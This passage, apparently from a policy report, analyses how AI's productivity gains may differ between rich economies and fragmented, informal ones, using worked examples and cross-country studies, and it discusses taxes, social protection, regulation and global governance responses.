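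| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.02% |

Exposure is half the American level, in line with the World Bank's estimate for poorer countries. The share worth automating shrinks in proportion to current use of AI agents and process automation. At American rates of use, firms employing about 36 percent of workers in the concentrated economy use these tools, against 4 percent in the fragmented one. The saving is a third smaller because a 100-dollar subscription is a larger share of a wage of only 3,000 dollars.

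Adoption accounts for most of the difference between the two economies' gains. Raising adoption in the other economy to the concentrated economy's level would increase its gain from 0.02 to 0.22 percent, while doubling its exposure would increase the gain only to 0.05 percent. However, the ratio between the two economies' gains is sensitive to how adoption is measured, falling from about 28 to about 13 when chatbot adoption is used instead of agent adoption.

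The theorem's assumption of efficiency is also least believable here. Informal workers make up about 70 percent of the workforce in emerging and developing economies but produce only a third of output. If one worker in every hundred moved from an informal firm to a formal one and became as productive as the average worker there, output would rise by about 1.7 percent. That is an upper limit, since the people who move may be less skilled than those already in formal jobs. But it is far larger than the 0.02 percent, and the same calculation applies in reverse if AI pushes people out of formal work. In a fragmented economy, forecasters may learn more from how AI moves workers between firms than from its cost savings.

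### What the cross-country studies find

The World Bank's 2026 report extends Acemoglu's approach to 52 countries and finds that advanced economies gain more than twice as much as emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption accounts for two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure for the rest. The gap is much smaller than in the made-up example, probably because "emerging and developing" includes many middle-income countries with plenty of large firms.

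In the report's most optimistic case, poorer economies still catch up with advanced ones, but more slowly. AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in the others, so the poorer group's lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.3. The ratio of advanced economies' total output to that of poorer economies would halve in about 25 years without the AI boost and in about 56 years with it. Output per person would converge more slowly than total output because poorer countries' populations are growing faster. The report presents these growth rates as averages for the 2020s. If the boost began in 2026, reaching those averages would require about 6 extra points of growth a year in advanced economies through 2029, so the rates are better read as growth once the gains have arrived.

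The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), by Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm, gives scenarios for global productivity growth, which is 0.8 percent a year without AI. From 2026 to 2039, AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in the first scenario and 1 point in the second, and it raises growth to 2.7 percent in the third. Kose and Stamm apply the same gain to rich and poor countries and describe the results as upper bounds, so their scenarios can't be used to forecast the income gap between the two groups.

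Cerutti and colleagues allow AI's effect on productivity to differ across countries. They start with a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it by each region's exposure to AI and its score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They then use a model of world trade and investment to estimate the effect on GDP.

| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
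|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Other emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but the effect on relative incomes is small. GDP per person in high-income countries is about 50 times that in low-income ones, and the high case would raise this to about 51. The dollar gap grows far more, because 5 percent of a large income is worth more than 3 percent of a small one. In the model, AI also makes American services such as health care cheaper, and the dollar loses value in real terms against poorer countries' currencies, so the gap would widen less at market exchange rates than in constant prices.

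If export controls or shortages halved the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, the American GDP gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. The model leaves out unemployment, foreign-owned firms and the cost of reorganising a business, and leaving out the last two probably overstates poor countries' gains.

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Bank for International Settlements) that if AI adds 0.5 percent a year to American productivity for a decade, GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. The difference falls below 1 point if countries close half of their preparedness gap with the United States.

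Both studies rely on the same preparedness index, with data from 2023, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The index gives low-income countries about half the score of advanced economies, but *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in low-income countries use ChatGPT only about a tenth as much as people in high-income countries. If current use is a better guide than the index, both models understate the gap between rich and poor countries.

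Chaar and colleagues, writing for the OECD, compared AI exposure, adoption and the gain on each task across country income groups to see whether AI will help richer or poorer countries more. They found no clear sign that the gain on a given task depends on a country's income, so poorer countries' disadvantage comes from having fewer suitable tasks and fewer people able to use AI for them. A young workforce and knowledge from abroad help, but probably not enough to offset this. They cite forthcoming OECD projections of only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year in countries that lack the infrastructure and skills for AI. Those projections cover OECD and G20 members, so the poorest countries could gain even less.

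The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the most pessimistic about inequality and the least explicit about its arithmetic. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, argues that poor countries are both less able to use AI and less able to pay for retraining or welfare when it disrupts work. His evidence is mostly the IMF's preparedness index and data on skills and internet access. He also writes that AI could add 2 percent or more to annual growth, but gives no derivation. That is about as large as the boost in Kose and Stamm's most extreme scenario, and it is hard to reconcile with the productivity gains of up to 5 percent in finance and health care in UNDP's web summary of the report, unless those gains recur every year or two. His argument about poor countries does not depend on the growth figure, which forecasters should leave out.

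### The case for convergence

Expertise is scarcest in poor countries, so the cheap expertise AI provides should be worth most there. A trader in a town with no accountant could get help with her accounts for the first time, while a firm in Chicago would only slightly reduce its accounting costs. The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries, and that it puts far fewer jobs at risk in developing economies.

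Public services could improve too. UNDP reports that new flood-forecasting systems in north-east India have doubled prediction accuracy and given people more warning. Gains like these reach families whose employers will never buy AI, but GDP figures are slow to reflect them. Statisticians often value a public clinic at its running cost, and a child who learns to read sooner won't earn more for another ten years.

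Poor countries can also copy technology that others have paid to invent. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 84 percent adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers, while fewer than 1 percent try to advance AI itself. Chinese developers have made copying even cheaper by releasing strong models that anyone can build on.

The World Bank says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but this can't be about income. Fitting a century of 2 percent annual growth into ten years would require growth of 22 percent a year, and the Bank's most optimistic figure for these countries is 4.9 percent.

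Depth of use is the main reason to doubt that convergence will come soon. Copying a model is much cheaper than copying a firm that has reorganised around one. Earlier technologies reached poor countries with shrinking delays, but the gap in use grew and incomes diverged. Chaar and colleagues find that poor countries skipped a stage in communications by going straight to mobile phones, but did not do so in advanced production automation. Cheap advice does not always help either, and some Kenyan owners lost money by following it.

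Payments to foreign suppliers also take income out of a country. In the fragmented economy, AI saves a firm 300 dollars a year per worker and the subscription costs 100, so a third of the saving goes to the supplier, who is usually abroad. In the concentrated economy, the supplier's share is 2.5 percent, and the money stays in the country if the supplier and customer are both American. Few poor countries host much of the industry. The 24 poorest have less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). The 18 percent saving in the Hulten calculation is already net of the subscription, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Profits that a foreign-owned company earns inside the country are a separate matter, since they count towards the country's GDP but not its national income.

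This second objection is weaker than the first. Competition and free models could push subscription prices towards zero, and some money flows the other way because low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of goods used for AI, such as chips and electronics. However, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand lead that trade, and none of them is among the poorest countries.

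Over the next ten years, slower catch-up by poorer countries seems more likely than either convergence or a new great divergence. The case for convergence is stronger for health and schooling than for measured income, and stronger for the 2040s than for the 2030s.

### Who gains inside a country

National averages don't show who gets the money. In the fragmented economy, for example, AI saves the factory with 400 employees a tenth of its wage bill.

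| Who | Change per year |
|---|---|
| 40 workers who lose their jobs | −$120,000 |
| AI supplier | +$40,000 |
| Consultants, software and other fixed costs | +$20,000 |
| Factory owner | +$60,000 |

If the 40 workers find jobs that pay as well, the country is at least 60,000 dollars better off. But if they end up in informal work at 40 percent of their old pay, they recover only 48,000 dollars. If the supplier and consultants are all foreign, national income then falls by 12,000 dollars, even though the owner made a sensible decision. In that case, the country breaks even only if the displaced workers earn at least half their old pay. Hulten's theorem can mislead most in such situations because it counts the whole cost saving as a gain.

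The owner could share the 60,000 dollars, enough to raise the remaining 360 workers' pay by 5 to 6 percent, but nothing in the calculation requires it. The World Bank's 2026 report cites a European study in which labour's share of income fell in regions that doubled their AI innovation. The report gives two inconsistent figures for the fall, both under one percentage point, from an average of 52 percent. The study measures where people invent AI, so it may be a poor guide to places that only use it. The division between owners and employees also leaves out most people in a fragmented economy, such as self-employed traders, who are both and keep whatever they gain.

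Studies of Chinese firms have found that AI raises productivity more in large firms and in those that were already productive. If that holds elsewhere, the productivity gap between a few big employers and other firms will widen, and the big employers' workers and owners will benefit most.

Gambacorta and colleagues write that informal workers are at greater risk of automation, but they give no figures, and in South Asia formal workers are far more exposed to AI. The claim makes more sense if it is about how much losing work hurts informal workers. They are less likely to lose work to AI, but those who do have no severance pay or unemployment insurance. Because formal workers have more to gain or lose from AI, it could widen the pay gap between the two groups if it mainly assists formal workers and narrow it if it mainly replaces them.

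### Slower adoption, wider gaps and fewer lost jobs

The two made-up economies show how a country can fall behind without losing many jobs. Before AI, pay in the concentrated economy is 13.3 times that in the fragmented one. AI then automates 9.1 percent of paid work in the concentrated economy, and the displaced workers there find equally productive jobs. The table compares what happens if the fragmented economy adopts AI slowly, with 6 percent of its workers in adopting firms, or as fast as the concentrated one. The table uses average pay as income and excludes the cost of AI.

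| Fragmented economy | Jobs' worth of work automated, per 1,000 | Income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 6 | 14.5 times |
| Fast adoption, displaced workers equally productive elsewhere | 91 | 13.3 times |
| Fast adoption, displaced workers 40% as productive elsewhere | 91 | 14.0 times |

Slow adoption widens the income gap between countries but disrupts almost nobody. When a country adopts quickly, the gap stays the same only if displaced workers find good jobs. Otherwise, the country still falls behind, with fifteen times as much disruption as under slow adoption. In that case, subscriptions would cost about 3 percent of wages, using up most of the remaining 3.6 percent gain.

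On average, the early evidence looks like the first row. Across poorer countries, job postings for easily replaced work have fallen only slightly, and the fall is not statistically significant, although AI has already reduced hiring for some white-collar jobs in South Asia and China. Poorer countries are also missing out on new jobs. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs that called for AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

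Low job losses in a poor country are therefore weak evidence that the country is benefiting from AI, since losses would also be low if it were falling behind. To tell the two apart, forecasters need to track the country's output per worker relative to richer countries, and what people earn a year after leaving formal jobs.

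## Choosing policies for an economy of small and informal firms

In the two made-up economies, slow adoption widened the income gap, while fast adoption put many more formal jobs at risk. A government should decide early how fast it wants AI adoption to be, because the pace affects how much protection workers will need and how much money it must raise. Some choices are also hard to reverse. For example, a country that attracts data centres with a 20-year tax holiday gives up revenue it may later want for displaced workers.

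### Whether to speed up adoption

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later consider building frontier models. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in a press release (World Bank, 2026) that these countries "must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did.

The results from small AI tools are the strongest argument for acting quickly. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers did. In Ghana, a text-message mathematics tutor produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, for about five dollars a student.

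AI tools can perform badly in places they were not adapted for. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. An eye-screening system elsewhere rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' images because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training data. The World Bank counts only 17 studies with causal evidence from low-resource settings among 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, so a government that rushes to buy these tools will mostly be buying untested products.

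The main argument against hurrying automation is that wages are low. The robot in the earlier payback example costs about 18,100 dollars a year and replaces two workers who earn 3,000 dollars each. A government could cover the difference with a subsidy of about 12,100 dollars a year, but it would be spending about twice the workers' combined wages to eliminate their jobs.

Taxes can have a similar but less noticeable effect. American businesses pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment or software, but over the last four decades they have paid an average of 25 percent on hiring people for the same tasks. Suppose a low-wage country taxed automation at 5 percent and labor at 25 percent, and an AI system that costs 3,400 dollars a year before tax could do the whole job of a clerk who costs 3,000. A firm would keep the clerk if there were no taxes, but taxes raise the cost of the clerk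 to 3,750 dollars and the cost of the system to 3,570, so the firm automates. The country spends 3,400 dollars to replace 3,000 dollars' worth of work, and the government collects 170 dollars instead of 750.

The World Bank also warns against taxes that favour software over staff, so its advice to hurry is not an argument for subsidising automation. A government can pay for tools that help owners and workers do more, tax software and labour at similar rates, and let wages determine when firms replace people. Similar tax rates are safer than a list of approved tools, because the same scheduling program may help a clerk in one firm and replace a clerk in another.

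Exporters of office services have less reason to wait, because their foreign customers may automate the work anyway.

### Matching the help to the barrier

The World Bank names lack of information and lack of finance as the main reasons firms in its survey don't use AI or don't use more of it. But its measure of lack of finance was the answer "too expensive", which can also mean that a tool isn't worth its price. A loan helps owners who can't pay upfront for a tool that would be profitable, but it only adds debt if the tool costs more than it saves.

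The survey also leaves out the smallest businesses. A street seller may need a phone before anything else, and in low-income countries a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income.

| Barrier | Possible help | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing which tools work | Rated directories, advisers, worked examples | In Nigeria, ratings on an online marketplace moved firms towards better-rated business services | Many firms undervalue advice and don't take it up |
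| Not being able to judge a tool's advice | Training in business skills | Training improved practices and performance in very small informal firms | It takes up owners' working time |
| Cost of a phone | Lower taxes, payment by instalments | Handset purchases rose by over 200 percent after Kenya removed a 16 percent tax | Mobile money was also spreading, so the tax cut may not explain all of the rise |
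| No bank card to pay a foreign supplier | Local resale through mobile money | Only 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries have a debit card | The reseller adds a margin |

Giving phones away is less reliable than making them cheaper. When a programme in Tanzania gave women smartphones, household consumption rose, but most of the women sold or lost the phones within a year.

Vouchers, a common way to offset high setup costs, can be poor value. In the fragmented economy, a voucher for half of the 20,000-dollar fixed cost lowers the adoption threshold from 100 workers to 50 and raises coverage from 6 to 10 percent. But a third of the firms that claim it would have adopted anyway. As a result, the voucher costs the government about 220 dollars a year for each extra worker reached, more than the 200 dollars per worker that adoption saves firms after running costs.

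A shared tool can do better than a voucher because it lowers the cost rather than just moving it to taxpayers. Suppose a government pays for a shared inventory and accounting system that cuts each firm's fixed cost to 2,000 dollars. In a fragmented economy with a million firms, this would be worth about 63 million dollars a year to firms, provided that the time it saves goes to equally useful work. That is also the most the government should spend on it each year. The World Bank similarly proposes offering low-cost AI tools in local languages as public infrastructure, like India's UPI payment system. A state-funded system may be bad and drive out better ones, but paying competing suppliers by results would reduce that risk.

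Lenders can also use payment records to assess owners who have no bank history, as M-Pesa has done in Kenya. But in simulations with data from one financial technology company, credit-scoring models discriminated against women. Owners who avoid tax might go back to cash if they expected the tax office to see these records. A government that wants lenders to use this data should be careful about using it for tax inspections.

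Offering help only to registered firms would be a mistake because it would exclude most of the businesses that small AI is for. Free registration has persuaded few informal owners to register, and inspections, tax cuts and cash payments have persuaded only some.

Some registration rules are worth removing anyway. Ethiopia has required new firms to show an office lease before they can get a tax number, which shuts out digital businesses run from home. Tunisia's Startup Act goes further by giving eligible firms tax exemptions and simpler customs procedures. These firms were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than others, although they may have been more promising from the start. They added 2 workers on average, compared with 1.8 in other firms, so the law seems to have helped start-ups survive more than it helped them grow.

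### Protecting people whom payroll insurance misses

Most social insurance schemes treat contributors as employees, usually with standard formal jobs, according to the legal scholars Nicola Smit and Letlhokwa Mpedi, quoted in United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence, the Informal Economy and the Future of Social Security*. The World Bank reports that 70 percent of formal workers worldwide contribute to at least one social protection programme, compared with 37 percent of informal workers. In low-income countries, three people in four would receive nothing if they lost their jobs.

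Insuring formal workers against automation does not have to cost much. A fund that pays displaced workers half their wages for six months would cost 0.15 percent of one year's total pay if AI displaces 6 workers in every thousand, as in the slow-adoption case. If AI displaces 91 in every thousand, the fund would cost 2.3 percent, or less than half a percent a year when spread over five years.

Informal workers are much harder to insure, because officials can't easily verify that they have lost work. A food seller who loses a fifth of her customers when a call centre closes has no dismissal letter to show. There are three main ways to protect people like her:

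- **Savings accounts.** Rwanda's EjoHeza, which people can use from a mobile phone, has no minimum contribution and stays with workers when they change jobs. It took five years to reach 3 million savers. Someone who earns 200 dollars a month and saves 5 percent of it would have 240 dollars after two years, little more than a month's pay.
- **Insurance paid from general taxes.** This can cover illness, maternity and old age, which officials can verify whatever a person's job is. Thailand and Costa Rica go part of the way by subsidising some informal or self-employed workers' contributions.
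- **Cash transfers.** These need no proof of a lost job, and they can reach people whose income falls without stopping. Togo set up a digital cash programme rapidly during the COVID-19 pandemic because mobile money was already widespread.

Critics of tax-funded insurance say it rewards informality, because informal workers get free what formal workers pay for through their wages. Paying for everyone's basic cover from general taxes would address this objection. It would also let the government cut payroll taxes, which would make staff cheaper relative to software.

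The main problem with cash transfers is their cost. Low-income countries spend only 1.6 percent of GDP on all social protection, compared with 6.4 percent in upper-middle-income countries. If pay makes up 53 percent of GDP, giving every worker 5 percent of average pay would cost about 2.7 percent of GDP. Giving it only to the poorest third would cost 0.9 percent, but officials would have to identify them. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did. A scheme that relied on phones would also miss many people in low-income countries, where 37 percent of adults don't own a phone.

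The World Bank suggests that payments could start automatically after warning signs, such as a jump in unemployment claims in one occupation. A climate programme in the Sahel already works this way, and in Niger its early payments improved people's consumption and well-being. For AI, the trigger should be a fall in incomes in a town or trade, whatever the cause, because proving that AI was responsible could take years.

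The size of the group at risk is uncertain too. The World Bank says highly exposed workers and firms with little capacity to use AI well account for about 10 percent of employment in low- and middle-income countries, or about 43 million workers. These figures can't both be right, because 43 million is 10 percent of only 430 million, and there are about 2 billion informal workers alone. A budget based on the percentage would be several times larger than one based on the headcount.

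A low-income country could start with a register of households and a way to pay them, then add transfers for the poorest and basic health cover as revenue grows. Unemployment insurance for formal employees is cheap to add, but it will not cover most of the people who lose income indirectly.

### Paying for it

Automation can reduce tax revenue even when it raises profits. The factory with 400 employees in the earlier example keeps half of the 120,000 dollars it saves in wages as extra profit. Suppose payroll taxes make up a quarter of its staff costs and the other tax rates are as shown.

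| Tax | What it applies to | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | $120,000 less spent on staff | −$30,000 |
| 30% tax on the factory's profit | $60,000 more profit | +$18,000 |
| 30% tax on the supplier's profit | Profit that the supplier books abroad | $0 |
| 16% consumption tax on the AI subscription | $40,000, but the factory reclaims the tax | $0 |
| 5% digital services tax | The supplier's $40,000 of local sales | +$2,000 |

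The government ends up 10,000 dollars a year worse off, before paying anything to the 40 workers who lost their jobs.

The fourth row reflects the rules of value added tax, the most common kind of consumption tax. Registered firms reclaim the tax they pay on supplies, but an unregistered shopkeeper can't, so a tax on AI subscriptions raises her costs and not the factory's. For her, the price of a 100-dollar subscription rises to 116 dollars. A tool that saves a tenth of a worker's pay is then worth buying only if the wage is at least 1,160 dollars, up from 1,000. A government that wants small firms to use AI could exempt the cheapest subscriptions.

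A consumption tax on most goods and services is still the most dependable source of revenue, because anyone who spends the gains inside the country pays it. It takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn, but the government can return the money. Suppose one family spends 200 dollars a month and another spends 2,000, and the tax rises by 5 percentage points. The first family pays an extra 10 dollars and the second an extra 100. If the government splits the 110 dollars equally, each family gets 55 dollars back, and the poorer one is 45 dollars better off.

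Profit taxes fall directly on the few large firms that gain most, and tax inspectors can find those firms. But a foreign-owned company can move profit abroad by paying its parent more for software. Governments also give up this revenue to attract investment. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign cloud and data-centre operators that runs until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity. The World Bank warns that such offers could lead countries to undercut one another.

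A digital services tax is easy to collect because a few companies make most of the sales. However, suppliers can pass it on to customers, and their home governments may retaliate with tariffs. It would also raise only 2,000 dollars out of a 120,000-dollar saving here. The World Bank also suggests charging large firms and platforms that benefit from AI a fee to fund retraining, but someone would have to work out which firms had benefited and by how much.

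For most poor countries, a broad consumption tax with money returned to households should come first, followed by a profit tax without long tax holidays. A digital services tax can supplement these but not replace them.

### Making rules reach small firms

AI laws can place duties on the company that supplies a system or on the organisation that uses it (the deployer). In Colorado and Texas, deployers can limit their legal liability by following a recognised framework for managing AI risks. It is reasonable to expect this of a bank, but a two-person shop will not have such a framework.

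Inspection would also fail. In a fragmented economy with a million firms, about 630 have 100 or more workers. If an inspector can visit 200 firms a year, three or four inspectors could check all 630 annually, but checking every firm would take 5,000 inspectors.

Legal requirements for suppliers and platforms can reach small users without anyone having to visit them. A regulator could require a chatbot company to test its product in local languages, or a messaging service to accept complaints by voice message. The Philippine government blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit content until the supplier had stronger safeguards in place.

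This approach has gaps. A supplier may not know that a shopkeeper is using its chatbot to decide which customers get credit. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A large supplier can also threaten to leave a small market. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might withdraw from the country.

Regulators in poor countries have few resources for such disputes. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators in poor countries could share the work with their counterparts elsewhere, as the British and Australian authorities did when they jointly investigated the facial recognition company Clearview AI. They should also check their countries' trade agreements, because some restrict governments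 from demanding a supplier's source code or algorithms.

Deployers should keep some duties when they make decisions about other people and are large enough for regulators to find, as lenders, hospitals and delivery platforms usually are. Mexico, for example, requires digital platforms to tell workers when algorithms make decisions about them and to let them request a human review.

The World Bank recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and applying existing laws where those fall short. In Senegal, for example, the data protection authority used existing law to block the use of facial recognition to monitor employees. Voluntary standards are a weaker safeguard, because a supplier can ignore them when they conflict with its profits. Developing countries also have little say over the standards, since they make up only a third of the members of the main international committee on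 AI standards.

### Depending on a few foreign suppliers

Five American companies expect to spend more than 750 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, and the hardware for one supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated 7 billion. Few developing countries could match this spending, and the World Bank calls trying to build everything at home a potential "development trap". A national data centre still needs foreign chips, and it may be unpopular. Residents of the Malaysian state of Johor have protested against the rapid growth of data centres there.

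Using and adapting existing models is far cheaper. For models about as good as the first ChatGPT, the price of processing a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) fell from about 20 dollars in late 2022 to 7 cents in late 2024. Adapting a model requires local data, which can also be cheap to collect. A project in Malawi expanded the available high-quality audio in the Chichewa language from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of less than 10 dollars an hour.

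Countries that adapt models depend on companies continuing to release them openly. The open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2025, and Meta, once a major source of open models, has made its latest one proprietary. The World Bank's chart shows an uneven decline, with a rise to 50 percent in 2023 and almost no change between 2024 and 2025, although the World Bank calls the decline steady. For a small firm, the share matters less than whether at least one good open model exists. Anyone who has a copy of an open model can keep using it, although old models will become less useful, especially for detecting fraud and cyberattacks.

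Countries have more bargaining power when they negotiate together. They could buy cloud computing in bulk, require suppliers to let customers move their data elsewhere, or share a regional data centre, as the African Union has begun to do. Keeping such a group together is hard because each member can gain by offering a supplier a private tax deal. Bulk buying is probably the easiest place to start, since a member that leaves the group loses its discount.

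### Sharing the gains

Some data projects already try to share the gains from AI. Under NOODL, a licence for African language data, users from outside Africa and the developing world must pay royalties or give other benefits to the data's providers. A licence like this can bring money to communities that produce valuable data, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper whose data has no buyers.

A levy on AI companies would spread the money more widely. At the July 2026 rate, a 1 percent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise 1 billion dollars a year, or about 48 cents for each of the world's 2.1 billion informal workers. That is far too little for cash transfers, so at today's revenues the levy would do more good by paying for shared tools such as phone advice for farmers, which can cost as little as 15 cents per person per year.

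No government has committed to anything like this. The largest political agreement of 2026, the New Delhi Declaration, came out of India's AI Impact Summit in February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed it. More joined later, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) puts the total at 89 countries and the European Union. The United States and China both endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

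The preamble to the Delhi AI Declaration, reprinted in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". But the declaration is non-binding and contains no concrete commitments, and the initiatives it mentions, such as pooling research capabilities across countries, are voluntary. A draft in a Council of the EU (2026) document refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

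CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. The United Nations (2026) describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs reported "emerging convergence" on several points, including that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit from AI. Their summary does not oblige anyone to close those gaps.

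Even so, countries usually absent from AI governance talks could speak at the meeting. Before it, 118 countries had joined none of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other ways to cooperate are dwindling.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it to keep their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each decide how. Signatories from outside Europe include the United States, Japan, Mexico and Peru. The treaty is about rights rather than money or computing power, so a finance ministry in a poor country should not count on either from abroad when planning its AI spending.
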